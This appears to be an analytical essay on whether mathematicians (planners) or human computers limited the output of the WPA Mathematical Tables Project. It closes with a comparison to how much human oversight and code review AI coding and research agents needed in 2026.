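NSA writes that "few, if any, errors were ever found" in the project's publications, and independent comparisons mostly support this. Lowan lent the project's table of powers to the British Association, whose staff compared it with their own figures. They found no errors in it, although the same set of comparisons turned up errors in seven other works. Roegel checked a number of values in the exponential table and also found no errors. Davis credits unusual precautions in preparing the final stencils, where a copying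 error would have undone the earlier checks.

However, powers, exponentials and logarithms are among the easier functions the project tabulated. Good results for them are weaker evidence about the project's tables of Bessel functions, where the planners had more chances to choose a poor method or misjudge how many terms of a series to keep.

The contents pages of the National Research Council's quarterly on mathematical tables list ten errata notices under the project's name between 1943 and 1945, and another under "Lowan, etc." So "if any" is wrong. It is harder to say whether "few" is right, because one notice can cover a single misprint or a great many errors. A notice in the same journal about J. Y. Dreisonstok's navigation tables reports 2,892 errors.

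The number of notices is not especially damaging for an office that published so much. The same contents pages list three for Johann Peters, whose eight-figure trigonometric table the journal's contributors used to check other people's work. The project's tables contained some errors, but its reputation for accuracy seems deserved, at least for the elementary functions that outsiders tested.

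## What it means for planners to be the bottleneck

Worksheets and differencing let people with little schooling do most of the arithmetic and most of the checking. The planners kept the jobs that nobody else in the office could do. Whether those jobs held back the rest of the project is a separate question that must be stated more precisely before evidence can settle it.

A resource is a bottleneck if adding more of it would raise output and adding more of the others would not. For the tables project, the claim is that over some period another planner would have led to more finished tables, and another hundred computers would not. The small number of planners does not show this by itself, because the project may not have needed more.

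A shortage of planners would have been visible on the computing floor, where either the computers would have run out of worksheets or finished sheets would have piled up waiting for review. If the project had been short of computers instead, blank worksheets would have piled up.

The claim that planners were the bottleneck is about finished tables, meaning tables that somebody wanted and that were checked and ready to print. The number of values is a poor measure of output because the planners could always increase it, with almost no extra planning, by halving the step between entries, and many of the extra values would have been of little use to anyone. By that measure, the project could hardly ever have been short of planners.

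The claim also has to be about trained planners. The 1940 recruits did not know numerical analysis until Blanch taught them, so each probably reduced the time available for planning at first. And if every plan had to go through Blanch, she would have been the bottleneck rather than the Planning Committee, and a thirteenth mathematician would not have helped much even after training.

### Other problems that look similar

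The project was short of nearly every skill, not just planning. The blog post *Handbook of Mathematical Functions, by Abramowtiz and Stegun* (2017) quotes a history that places the committee at a few desks in one corner of a vast floor, overseeing 450 people, many of whom did not know the steps of long division. Since only one or two people did division, a table that needed a lot of it could have been delayed even when the planners had time to spare. Teaching long division to a few more people would have fixed this, and that is much easier than finding another planner like Blanch.

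The two shortages overlap. The well-educated assistants in earlier computing offices needed less planning because they could work out many steps themselves, so an office with too few planners could hire better computers instead. The tables project could not do this because it had to hire its computers from among the unemployed. The claim that planners were the bottleneck means that hiring more of the computers available to the project would not have raised output.

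A limit on how many people one manager can supervise also differs from a shortage of planners. Somebody has to notice who is stuck, who is absent and who has picked up the wrong sheet. This work grows with the number of people in the room, but it doesn't require a mathematician. Rankin mentions floor supervisors, who looked over the worksheets before Blanch did. If the project had been short of supervision, more floor supervisors would have fixed it.

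At a true bottleneck, adding another worker doesn't increase output. Some economic models of management describe a milder limit, where each new worker adds less than the one before but still adds something. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of this literature, discusses a 1978 model by Robert Lucas in which a manager with skill α and n workers produces αf(n), where f grows more slowly than n. If f(n) is the square root of n, for example, a manager needs four times as many workers to double output.

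A large fixed amount of planning work is the easiest of these problems to confuse with a shortage of planners. Suppose that planning a table takes 600 hours and the arithmetic takes 50,000. Twelve planners can finish the plan in 50 hours each, while 450 computers need about 111 hours each for the arithmetic. The planners can therefore have the next plan ready long before the computers need it. Planning holds up the office only if it takes longer than the arithmetic for the same table, or if the planners have too much other work.

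### What took up the planners' time

The planners had a lot of other work to do. With 37.5 computers for each planner, a planner had only 96 seconds to spend on each hour of a computer's work. That time had to cover three kinds of work. One grew with the number of tables, another with the number of values, and the third with the number of computers.

Planning time is the hours that planners must spend once on each table, however many values it holds. In Grier's account, it includes searching the libraries for methods, turning them into worksheets and designing the checks. Blanch also had to organise the work so that the computers always had something to do and results came out on a regular schedule. Calculating the starting values is arithmetic, but it mostly counts as planning time too, because a few starting values were enough for a large table. The whole table of exponentials needed only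 72.

Review time is the number of planner hours needed for each value, including time spent verifying results on the planners' adding machines. According to Rankin, the worksheets let computers check one another's work, which the floor supervisors and then Blanch reviewed. The tables were so long that Blanch cannot have looked closely at all of the work.

She more likely looked at the places where a check had failed. If one entry in a thousand showed a break in its differences, and each break took a planner half an hour to sort out, then 100,000 entries would need 50 planner hours, or less than two seconds per entry. The review time therefore depended on how careful the computers were and how good the checks were, and the planners could reduce it by spending more time on planning.

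Planners also spent time training and caring for the computers, whatever the calculation. Blanch taught lunch-hour classes, for example, and people who were ill or disabled needed care. These hours grew with the size of the staff, and they were the only planner hours that would have done so even with no worksheets to fill in.

Some of Blanch's work fits none of these categories. Grier describes visitors who asked her how the project developed its plans, watched the floor, and then went home and set up similar offices without crediting hers. During the war she repeatedly applied for security clearances, and the government turned her down because she knew too many people with questionable backgrounds. It is simplest to treat such demands as reducing the hours a planner had available.

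### Ida Rhodes's days and evenings

The best evidence about the care these computers needed comes from Ida Rhodes. According to the notes in the Library of Congress' *Of Note*, Henry Tropp interviewed her on 21 March 1973 for a history project run by the Smithsonian Institution and a federation of computing societies. Rankin quotes her saying that looking after the computers took "a great percentage of my time" during the day. Her work with Blanch had to wait until the evening, when the telephone had stopped ringing and nobody needed their attention.

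According to MacTutor, the work Rhodes put off until the evening included consistency checking, so the hours she spent on care left her less time for review.

Rhodes was speaking thirty years after the WPA period ended, and her recollection covers only the years from 1940, when she arrived. Oswald (1996) notes in *Guide to the Computer Oral History Collection* that interviewees could edit their transcripts. Rhodes also had a reason to emphasise the care, because she felt that everybody had praised the tables but very few had noticed what the project did for the people who made them. None of this makes her account unlikely, but "a great percentage" could mean a third of the day or nearly all of it.

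In an eight-hour day, 450 computers worked 3,600 hours. Even if Rhodes spent all eight of her own hours looking after them, each hour of computing took only about 0.002 hours of planner time, or eight seconds. That would have been a heavy load for Rhodes but a light one for the Planning Committee as a whole, unless other planners were doing the same.

The care also probably does not count towards a shortage of planners, because looking after people with tuberculosis or epilepsy does not require mathematics. A nurse could have taken over this part of Rhodes's job. If care limited the project's output, the project was short of a nurse and was using a mathematician with two Cornell degrees instead. A second mathematician would also have helped, but would have been an expensive way to fill the gap.

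The planners' evening work suggests that they had more to do than fitted into a normal day, though they may simply have liked the quiet. But it also means that they could work longer hours when they had to, so a heavy workload did not necessarily delay any tables. Rhodes was used to long days. As a student, she had gone to classes in the morning and then worked a twelve-hour hospital shift from one o'clock.

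### How many computers one planner could keep busy

A simple model puts the three kinds of planner hours together. Suppose that a table has N values and takes P planner hours to plan. Each value takes c hours of a computer's time and s hours of review. Each hour that a computer works also takes h planner hours of training and care. The computers then need cN hours to make the table, and the planners need

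P + sN + hcN

Dividing this by cN gives the planner hours needed for each hour of computing:

P/(cN) + s/c + h

If everyone works the same hours, the number of computers that one planner can keep up with is 1 divided by this sum. The planners are the bottleneck when

planner ratio > 1 / (P/(cN) + s/c + h)

Nobody seems to have recorded the real values, so the example below uses invented ones. A table takes 600 hours to plan (P = 600), each value takes half an hour to calculate and check (c = 0.5), and a planner spends 18 seconds reviewing it (s = 0.005). Each hour of computing also takes 18 seconds of training and care (h = 0.005).

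| Values in the table | Computer hours | Planning hours | Review hours | Training and care hours | Most computers per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 50 | 25 | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 600 | 500 | 250 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 62 |

The limit of 37 for a table of 100,000 values is close to the recorded ratio of 37.5 only because the invented figures were chosen to give a limit near that ratio, so the match is not evidence about the project. Using Rhodes's eight seconds of care instead of 18, for example, would raise the limit to about 41.

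The model is more useful for showing what the limit depends on, which is mainly the size of the table. For a table of only 1,000 values, a planner cannot keep even one computer busy, because the plan takes longer than the arithmetic. As tables grow, the planning time per value shrinks towards zero, but the time needed for review, training and care does not, so the limit stays below 67 however large the table is.

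A few small jobs can therefore use up a lot of planner time. Suppose the office makes one table of 100,000 values and ten of 1,000 values. Together, the small tables need only a tenth as much arithmetic as the large one, but they lower the overall limit from 37 to 7.4. This assumes a small table takes as long to plan as a large one. If it took a tenth as long, the overall limit would be about 27.

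The planners also raised the limit by letting the computers run the checks. If the planners had spent a minute checking each value themselves, the limit for a table of 100,000 values would have been about 20.

Faster computers would have made a shortage of planners more likely. If adding machines had let the computers finish each table in half the time, the planning and review would still have taken just as long, and the limit would have fallen from 37 to about 20.

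But an office slightly over the limit has only a minor shortage of planners. With the invented figures, 12 planners and 450 computers working 40 hours a week on tables of 100,000 values are almost balanced. The planners are the bottleneck, but adding a thirteenth would raise output by only 1.5 percent, because the computers would then become the bottleneck. A sensible manager who could hire freely would aim for roughly this balance, so an office near its limit may just be well run. The WPA, however, aimed to employ people, which could easily have pushed the project past the limit.

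Hiring past the limit could even have reduced output. If the office in the example takes on another hundred computers, they have no worksheets to fill in, but planners still have to train and look after them. This takes 20 planner hours a week from planning and review, and the number of finished tables falls by about 5 percent.

The weakest assumption is that planner hours are fixed. If every planner worked two extra hours after an eight-hour day, as Rhodes and Blanch sometimes may have, the limit would rise by a quarter, from 37 to 46. The model also treats all planners as equally useful, which seems doubtful given how much depended on Blanch. It ignores timing as well. An office can have enough planner hours over a year and still leave its computers idle for a month because a difficult plan is late.

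### When workers have to ask for help

In the tables project, the planners did most of their thinking before the computers started work. In many offices, experts instead step in when someone gets stuck. The economist Luis Garicano modelled the second kind of office in 2000, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*.

In his model, workers deal with the problems they know how to solve and refer the rest to an expert. Suppose that each worker meets one problem an hour and refers a share q of them, and that each referral takes t hours of the expert's time. Then n workers take up nqt expert hours every hour. The expert only has one hour to give, so one expert can serve at most

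1/(qt)

workers. If workers refer 5 percent of their problems and each referral takes half an hour, the limit is 40. These figures are invented too.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain why the workers should learn the common problems and the experts the rare ones. If an expert knew how to solve a common problem and the workers knew only a rarer one, they could swap which problem they learn. Everyone would have as much to learn as before, but the workers would have fewer questions. The survey quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's summary of the general idea: "Direction substitutes for education". A worksheet is an extreme case, since it gives the directions before anyone has to ask.

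Asking takes a lot of experts' time in this model, partly because workers who cannot solve a problem do not know who can, so experts also spend time on questions they turn out to be unable to answer. The project kept some questions from reaching the planners by telling the adders exactly which group should get a sum with mixed signs.

Training reduces the number of questions, but it also takes planners' time. Suppose that a planner teaches a class of 30 computers for one hour a week, and that the class reduces referrals from 5 percent to 4 percent. In a 40-hour week, the class takes one planner hour for every 1,200 hours of computing. The limit rises from 40 to 48, so the class is worthwhile. If the class had only three people, it would take ten times as much planner time per person, and the limit would fall to about 35.

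Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also extend the model to several layers of managers. If floor supervisors can answer four out of every five questions, only 1 percent of the computers' problems reach the planners, and each planner can serve 200 computers instead of 40. Adding supervisors therefore lets an office employ more computers without hiring more mathematicians.

But this model leaves out planning time, so its limit is the same for a table of 1,000 values as for one of a million. In the earlier model's terms, qt covers only review, training and care. If these take 0.015 planner hours for each hour of computing, as in the invented figures, one planner can serve 67 computers. The largest tables approach this limit. Floor supervisors could have raised it by answering questions, but they could not have designed the next worksheet.

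## Whether a shortage of planners limited the project's output

Herbert Salzer, one of the project's mathematicians, came close to saying that its output depended on its planners. In a 1989 remark quoted by Roegel, he called Blanch "the one most responsible for the amount and high quality of the project's output". He would hardly have credited one planner with the amount if he thought the number of computers mattered most. But he was remembering a former boss after more than 40 years, and his praise would also fit a project with plenty of planners and one outstanding organiser.

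The other argument for the claim is that the planners were stretched. Rhodes spent much of her day on nursing, and new recruits had to learn numerical analysis before they could plan anything. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, reports that some of the computers thwarted the calculations and that a handful cared more about forming a union than about the work. Any sheets they spoiled on purpose would have made extra work for whoever reviewed them.

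John von Neumann thought the mathematical staff would be hard to replace. He knew their work because, according to Grier, he used the project to test linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. His opinion is good evidence that the planners were valuable, but it does not show that the project had too few of them, since staff can be hard to replace even when adding more would not increase output.

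### Idle computers and stretched tables

If the planners had fallen behind, the computers should have run out of worksheets. The accounts of the project by Grier, Rankin, NIST and NSA mention no idle computers and no finished sheets piling up for review. These accounts are short, though, and would not record something like a slack week in 1940.

A better reason to give little weight to their silence is that a planner who had no new table ready could halve the step in the current one and keep everybody busy for months. A shortage of planners would then have led to overlong tables rather than idle workers.

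Volumes III and IV of the logarithm table look like evidence that a shortage of planners limited the project's output. They run to 1,007 pages, but a reader with the first two volumes could have worked out any entry in a minute with a single subtraction. Computing them makes sense if the project had plenty of human computers but few new plans.

Stretching the tables also makes sense if the project simply had to keep people busy, which is how Roegel describes its purpose. The planners would then have done it even if they had time to spare. The US Army's codebreakers did much the same after the Second World War. According to NSA, they had a large staff, machines and no new assignments yet, so they calculated a table of the binomial distribution. Solomon Kullback, one of the codebreakers, later said they did it partly "as a means of keeping people busy".

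If outsiders were asking for tables that nobody had time to plan, the project was short of planners. If there were few such requests, the long tables were probably just a way to provide work. Roegel says that the project published an announcement in 1941 listing the tables it had finished, was working on and was considering. Unplanned requests would belong in the last group, but so would ideas that the planners had not yet judged worth pursuing, so even a long list would not settle the question.

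The National Bureau of Standards (1945) gives dates for one outside request. C. C. Kiess, a scientist at the Bureau, began a table of reciprocals in 1934 for people who work with spectra. So many of them asked for copies that the Bureau gave the manuscript to the project in March 1940. The project recalculated the reciprocals of every whole number from 100,000 to 200,009, compared them with Kiess's figures and published them in 1943.

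The table of reciprocals needed very little planning. Every entry is 1/n, and anyone who can multiply can check one, because a number times its reciprocal should be 1. A shortage of planners is therefore a poor explanation for the three years the table took. The project may have given it a low priority or waited for a printer, or the one or two people who could do division may have been busy.

### Machines and printing

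A shortage of calculating machines could also have limited output. If so, more machines would have produced more finished tables, instead of just making the worksheets run out sooner. The WPA's rule on labour-intensive methods largely kept the project from testing this. The same rule made a planner shortage less likely, because slower computers took longer to finish each plan.

If printing was the problem, finished tables should have been waiting to go to press. This is the only kind of queue for which there is some evidence. Between July 1943 and July 1945, the section for unpublished mathematical tables in the National Research Council's quarterly listed 13 items under the project's name. Twelve of them appeared by April 1944. The planners had finished, or nearly finished, their work on these tables.

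Some of the 13 may have been too specialised to print at all, so they were not necessarily waiting to be printed. They are also weak evidence about the relief years, since the journal only started in January 1943 and could not have listed an earlier backlog. Paper was short by the time the project printed the last logarithm volume. Roegel's copy uses two kinds of paper, with a note giving the war as the reason.

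But printing cannot have been the main limit before then. The project published 944 pages of tables in 1940 and 2,566 in 1941. Unless its printing budget grew enormously between those years, it could have printed more in 1940 if more had been ready.

### Reputation and demand

The project's low prestige put off good mathematicians, which made planners scarce. It may also have put off customers, which would have left the planners with less to do. The project would have turned work away if it was short of planners, and looked for more if it was short of customers.

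Lowan sought more requests by promoting the project as a computing office for the whole country, with moderate success, according to NIST. This is probably the best evidence against a shortage of planners, since a director with more requests than his staff could handle has little reason to seek others. However, Lowan may have wanted respectable customers more than extra work. In July 1941, for example, he and Blanch worked with Hans Bethe and another colleague to publish tables for models of stars in the *Astrophysical Journal*. Such collaborations were valuable to an office with the stigma of relief work, even if its planners were busy.

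It is also unclear how many people wanted tables as detailed as the project's. In January 1943, Archibald asked the readers of his quarterly which research problems needed tables with 15 or more decimal places (the project's logarithms had 16). His co-editor, Derrick Henry Lehmer, gave a good answer from his own field, number theory. Some quantities there are whole numbers too large to calculate directly, but a series can approximate them. Once the error is below one half, the nearest whole number is the exact value. For a huge number, getting the error that low can require extremely accurate terms.

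The journal had printed four replies on the subject by July, so these users existed. But Archibald knew as much about tables as anyone in America, and if he had to ask who they were, there cannot have been many.

### The Bureau's list as a test

The project got many pages out of each plan, as we would expect if planners were scarce and computers plentiful. The 16 long volumes dated up to 1942 cover only about nine subjects, and three of these (logarithms, probability functions, and a family of integrals of sines, cosines and exponentials) account for nine of the volumes. The four logarithm volumes have 2,009 of the 5,228 pages. The table of exponentials has 35,001 values in a single range, from −2.5 to 1 in steps of 0.0001.

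For the 344-page second volume on probability, the planners could reuse most of the mathematics from the first. The second volume gives the area under the bell curve that statisticians use, and the first gives the area under the same curve with the scale changed by a factor of √2. The computers could not copy the old entries, because the new ones fell at different points.

The 15 short papers from 1942 to 1944 that the National Bureau of Standards sold as reprints total 162 pages, less than a third of one logarithm volume. One two-page paper, by Lowan and Abraham Hillman, gives the first five solutions of an equation containing Bessel functions for each of six values of a constant, or 30 solutions in all.

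The table below sorts the Bureau's whole list by date. The page counts leave out introductions. The short papers include ten that the Bureau did not reprint and one from 1940 that it reissued in a 1941 volume.

| Year | Long volumes | Pages in long volumes | Short papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 3 | 1,020 | 2 |
| 1940 | 3 | 944 | 2 |
| 1941 | 7 | 2,566 | 2 |
| 1942 | 3 | 698 | 4 |
| 1943 | 3 | 1,014 | 9 |
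| 1944 | 1 | 392 | 7 |

As the staff shrank, the project produced fewer long volumes and more short papers, as we would expect if planners limited the variety of tables more than the number of values. Finding a reliable way to solve Lowan and Hillman's equation required a mathematician. Even if each of the 30 solutions had then taken a computer five hours, 450 computers would have finished them all in 20 minutes. A planner who had to keep that many people busy could take on few tables like this one.

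By contrast, the number of values depended mostly on the computers during the relief years, and perhaps on the supply of paper towards the end.

This test has several problems. The short papers began before the WPA left. Six date from 1939 to 1941, and four more came out between October and December 1942, months before the closure. Since journals take time to print papers, the planners must have written those four while the relief staff was still large.

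Much of the increase may also have come from Salzer, who wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 20 short papers that appeared from October 1942 onwards. Without them, the rate falls from about nine a year to about four, which is still higher than before. Many of his papers list coefficients that table makers themselves need for interpolation and similar tasks, so he may have been writing up work the project had already done.

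The Bureau says that after March 1943 the project put most of its effort into tables directly related to the war. Some customers may have wanted short tables, and secret ones would not be on a public list. The list also has two War Department handbooks that the table above leaves out, with 358 pages in 1943 and 565 in 1944. Including them makes the drop in long volumes much smaller.

By then the staff also had better machines and no longer had hundreds of relief workers to keep busy. This last change is the hardest to rule out as an explanation, because even planners with time to spare would have chosen long tables while the WPA was paying for labour and short ones afterwards. The list is decent evidence that the project gave up variety for length, but much weaker evidence that it did so because it lacked planners.

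### After the relief workers left

The closure was a rough experiment, because the project lost most of its computers but kept some of its experts. Of the ten technical staff named in the last two logarithm volumes, at least five (Blanch, Rhodes, Salzer, Milton Abramowitz and Jack Laderman) were still publishing for the project after March 1943. The Bureau and the Navy had absorbed 47 people, about a tenth of the project's peak staff.

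Output should have held up fairly well if the planners had been the bottleneck and had all stayed, but fallen by something like nine-tenths if the computers had been the bottleneck. Roegel lists 16 long volumes published by the project in the four years up to 1942 and 12 in the next seven. The rate fell from 4 a year to 1.7, or by 57 percent, which is between the two predictions.

The fall in output of about half fits too many explanations to show whether planners were the bottleneck. The computers may have mattered more than the figure suggests, since relief workers had already done part of the arithmetic for the later volumes. War work also took time away from long tables, which could account for part of the fall. And if half of the planners left, a shortage of planners could explain the fall by itself. Still, the strongest version of the claim, that the relief workers were surplus, seems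 wrong.

The unfinished tables are more informative. Some of the tables that Archibald had worried about in January 1943 were still unfinished in 1945, when the National Bureau of Standards planned to complete them as time allowed. These tables had already been planned, so the shortage after the closure was of people to carry out the plans, not of planners.

Archibald asked for a larger nucleus and calculating machines, but not for the return of the relief workers. Blanch remembered the smaller group similarly, crediting both its machines and its experience. According to MacTutor, after mentioning the equipment she said, "At that time we knew how to do things. We had expertise." Some of the material in the group's files was useful enough to be flown to Los Alamos. She gave no hint in these remarks that the group missed the hundreds of people it had lost, but there is no way to tell how much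 the machines and the experience each contributed.

By 1946 the group had become very versatile. The National Bureau of Standards lists 19 projects that its mathematics unit completed in the year to June 1947, when the tables project had between 48 and 60 people. At least two were papers by the unit's statisticians, and at least ten were for outside customers, including the Navy, the War Department and the Weather Bureau. They ranged from areas of circles to an equation for a "human centrifuge". The relief project, with several times as many people, had covered about nine subjects in its long volumes over four years.

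One unfinished calculation from that year shows how mathematical expertise could help. The staff had to evaluate an integral whose graph had many sharp peaks. In one case, they added up small slices numerically, which the Bureau called laborious. In another, which was already about 80 percent finished, they derived formulas for the curve near its peaks and added up slices only for the rest. Extra computers would have sped up the numerical work, but a mathematician was needed to derive the formulas.

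The same report has nine pages on projects under way and about two on new ones still being planned. This is a crude measure, since there is less to say about a project that has not started. But there was no obvious backlog of work waiting to be planned at that point, even though there were plenty of customers.

After the closure, the planners kept up a wide range of work without a large staff of computers, which on balance supports the idea that variety depended on them. It is less certain that more planners would have widened the range before 1943, because the relief project had little reason to vary its work.

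### De Prony's three groups

Gaspard de Prony's office, which produced the French *Tables du cadastre* in the 1790s, had many more mathematicians for its size than the WPA project. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) quotes a description of the office's three groups. Four or five eminent mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators who knew some analysis turned these into numbers and filled in the top line of each sheet. Then 70 to 80 computers, who only had to know how to add and subtract, filled in the other 99 lines.

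De Prony had about six computers for each planner, if both of his upper groups count as planners, while Blanch had 37.5. Her methods also needed fewer starting values. De Prony's calculators supplied one line in every hundred, while the table of exponentials had 72 key values for more than 53,000 entries, or about one in 740. The planners in New York had less of this work to do for each entry and could keep more computers supplied, so the higher ratio alone doesn't show that Blanch had too few planners.

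It is not clear that planners held de Prony back either. The work took nearly six years, according to Grier. If everyone worked the same hours, a calculator could spend about ten times as long on the top line of a sheet as a computer spent on an ordinary line without the computers running out of sheets. The top line took much more work because it had to include the differences that the computers would add, so ten times as long may have been about right, which would mean de Prony had balanced his groups well.

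Charles Babbage wanted to replace the third group with his Difference Engine. He claimed that it would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12, about the size of the two upper groups. Even if the machine had added perfectly, de Prony would still have needed all of his planners.

### Six mathematicians in Philadelphia

The WPA's navigation project in Philadelphia is a closer comparison, because it had the same employer and the same kind of staff but far less to plan. It repeated one kind of calculation, finding the height and direction of a star or planet for different positions at sea. The Navy had already published a volume for latitudes from 30 to 39 degrees, so the method was known. TIME reports that the workers were to make 9,000,000 computations for five more volumes of about 300 pages each, at a cost of $195,000, or about two cents per computation.

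Philadelphia had one mathematician for every 42 relief workers, about the same share as New York, even though it had so little to plan. If planning was the main use of the mathematicians' time, Philadelphia should have needed far fewer of them per worker than New York did.

Perhaps the Philadelphia mathematicians spent their time on review. The project had two people calculate each value independently before somebody checked it, and every disagreement had to be resolved. Or the WPA may have had a rough idea of how many supervisors it would pay for, whatever the work was. Either way, a ratio of about 40 to 1 was normal even where there was hardly anything to plan, so New York's ratio is weak evidence that Blanch's planners were overstretched.

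## Where human time goes when AI agents write code and run experiments

Nobody recorded how Blanch's planners divided their hours. Companies that use AI agents have much better records, because their systems log how long each agent runs, what it changes and who reviews the change. These logs leave a lot out, but researchers can use them to measure what they can only guess about the WPA project.

An AI research agent in late 2026 is usually a language model that can operate a computer. Two widely used agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A person describes a task, and the agent reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the output and tries again, sometimes for hours. One person can start several agents at once, and those agents can start others.

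According to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. They also specify the work, review it and help when something goes wrong, as the planners did for the WPA project's human computers.

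### How many agents one person runs

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour. Before June the figure had been below one. OpenAI published new figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's summary of the report, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

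At 5.7 to 1, a researcher working an eight-hour day has about ten and a half minutes for each hour an agent runs. A WPA planner had 96 seconds for each hour a human computer worked. But the researcher also has other things to do, and an agent does far more work in an hour than a person with a pencil, so there is more to review.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. This doesn't show how many agents people could run, because the other users may be unable to keep track of three, or may not have three separate jobs to hand out.

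*ParallelPilot* (2026) comes closer to measuring the limit, with a small experiment. It describes a tool, built after interviews with 14 developers, that plans tasks around how they depend on each other, records each agent's work and flags the agents that need attention. In a controlled study with 16 people, those using the tool finished more tickets (small programming jobs), ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them.

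This is decent evidence of a human bottleneck, because output rose when supervision became easier. But part of the bottleneck was keeping track of the agents, which software can do, much as floor supervisors could on the WPA's computing floor. The tool helped less with the harder part of the job. Participants could see when an agent needed them but did not always know how to redirect it, and some felt they knew the code less well than before.

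Developers also hand parts of the supervision to the agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one who has models from different companies audit each other's work because each misses different errors. Blanch had similarly learned that human computers who repeated a calculation by the same method could miss the same errors. Another developer built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, and freezes and sends an alert if anything odd happens. But a third still occasionally rewrites risky code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head".

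None of this shows how many agents a person can direct for months at a time. That number probably depends more on how often the agents need help than on the person.

### How often somebody has to step in

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. The share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

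Doubling the success rate does not double the number of tasks a researcher can oversee. Suppose that every unfinished task takes the same amount of a researcher's time and a finished one takes none. Researchers had to deal with 77 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54 in October, so each could oversee about 43 percent more tasks in October. The real gain would be smaller, since researchers have to look at the finished tasks too.

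Success also varies a lot between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Under the same assumptions, a researcher could oversee about three and a half times as many checks as inference tasks. A small amount of difficult work could therefore hold up an office with a good average success rate, just as a few short tables could use up much of a planner's week.

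The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise since March may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from the agents. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the ones that take longest to review.

The September post also says that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line reply or an afternoon of debugging. Without knowing how long the interventions took, we can tell from these figures that agents need people, but not whether a shortage of people's time limits the research.

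OpenAI expects such a shortage. It writes that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. High-level planning is likely to be one of them, since it still accounts for a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Computing power is another limit, and it may become more important as others ease.

Agents have already relieved one human bottleneck. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and went back to improving its systems. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. Comparable evidence, such as a shorter queue for an expert's help, is missing for the WPA project.

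The November report also includes a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. This compares having agents with having none, so people could still be the scarce resource on a team that already has agents. A WPA planner might likewise have given up several colleagues to keep 450 human computers, even with no use for an additional one.

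### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which from January 2024 to April 2026 followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company with several hundred engineers. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

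The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

AI's contribution to the rise is less certain. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods estimate average effects of only about 14 and 18 percent over all the months after adoption, and the 18 percent estimate is not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

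Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how reviews changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

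The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

These figures give a rough estimate of how scarce careful review was. The company merged 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the share that received a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, so only about 1.7 times as many received one. Most of this increase came from having more reviewers, and each reviewer commented on only about a tenth more pull requests than before. If the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, it could have merged only about 1.7 times as many pull requests instead of 3.1.

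Careful human review was therefore scarce, but this did not limit how many pull requests were merged, because the company merged more of them without it. The WPA's planners could not have relaxed their standards so easily, since a table full of errors is useless. They gave the checking to other people, who were doing arithmetic with a known right answer. An AI reviewer usually has to judge whether a change is sound, and that judgment is harder to verify.

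This may not have hurt the company much. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code repository. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company's gains as closer to an upper bound than to the industry average, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and encouraged experiments.

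*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for AI research. It measures the share of pull requests in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that a person other than the author had formally reviewed. That share stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fell below 30 percent for those from people who run fleets of agents.

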